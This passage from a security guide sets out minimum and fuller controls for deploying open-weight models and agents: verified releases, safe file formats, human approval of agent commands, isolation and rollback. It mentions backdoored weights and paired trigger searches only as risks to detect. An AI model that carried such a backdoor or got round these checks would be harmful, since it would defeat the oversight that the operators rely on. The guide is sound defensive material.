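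### A minimum set and a fuller one

A small team can adopt the controls in the middle column below without buying a specialised product. The last column lists additional controls for high-risk uses, such as an agent that can run commands or a model that handles patients' records.

| Area | Minimum for a small team | Added for a high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The original publisher's release, at a fixed version, with a saved hash | A valid signature from the expected publisher where one exists, and the organisation's own signature, checked at every load |
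| Files | Safetensors, or GGUF with a length check; no repository code; the publisher's chat template | Two scanners of different designs and a trial load in a sandbox |
| Behaviour | A few dozen typical tasks, and a person's approval for every command an agent runs | Paired tests against the original model and a trigger search, repeated after every change |
| Software | A lock file with hashes, a three-day cooldown and prompt security updates | An SBOM and an AIBOM, checked against several databases |
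| Access | A private network and a separate key for each person | A separate route for administration; nobody who can write to the model store holds the signing key |
| Isolation | No outbound connections by default and no stored passwords | A boundary around each project and staff who respond to alerts |
| Withdrawal | A saved copy of the last approved version | A written plan that staff have practised |

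The minimum set of controls is weakest against backdoored weights. A small team can reduce that risk by using a well-known publisher's original release instead of a stranger's fine-tune, and by denying the model access to passwords. The team should also name one person to receive security notices so that it doesn't miss urgent fixes.

The fuller set of controls can separate projects with boundaries created in software instead of a physical network for each one. Lee recommends this approach because he considers separate physical networks prohibitively expensive and unnecessary for most software companies. His company sells software boundaries, but his cost argument is reasonable, because a firewall rule is cheaper than a second set of cables and switches. For machines on an organisation's own premises, CoSAI recommends secure boot, which checks the signatures on a machine's startup software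 before running it. This guards against malware that would load before the serving program and its checks.

Some of these measures require more staff time than money. A hospital with no one to investigate a blocked connection at night should run its coding agent only during working hours, or remove the agent's permission to run commands.
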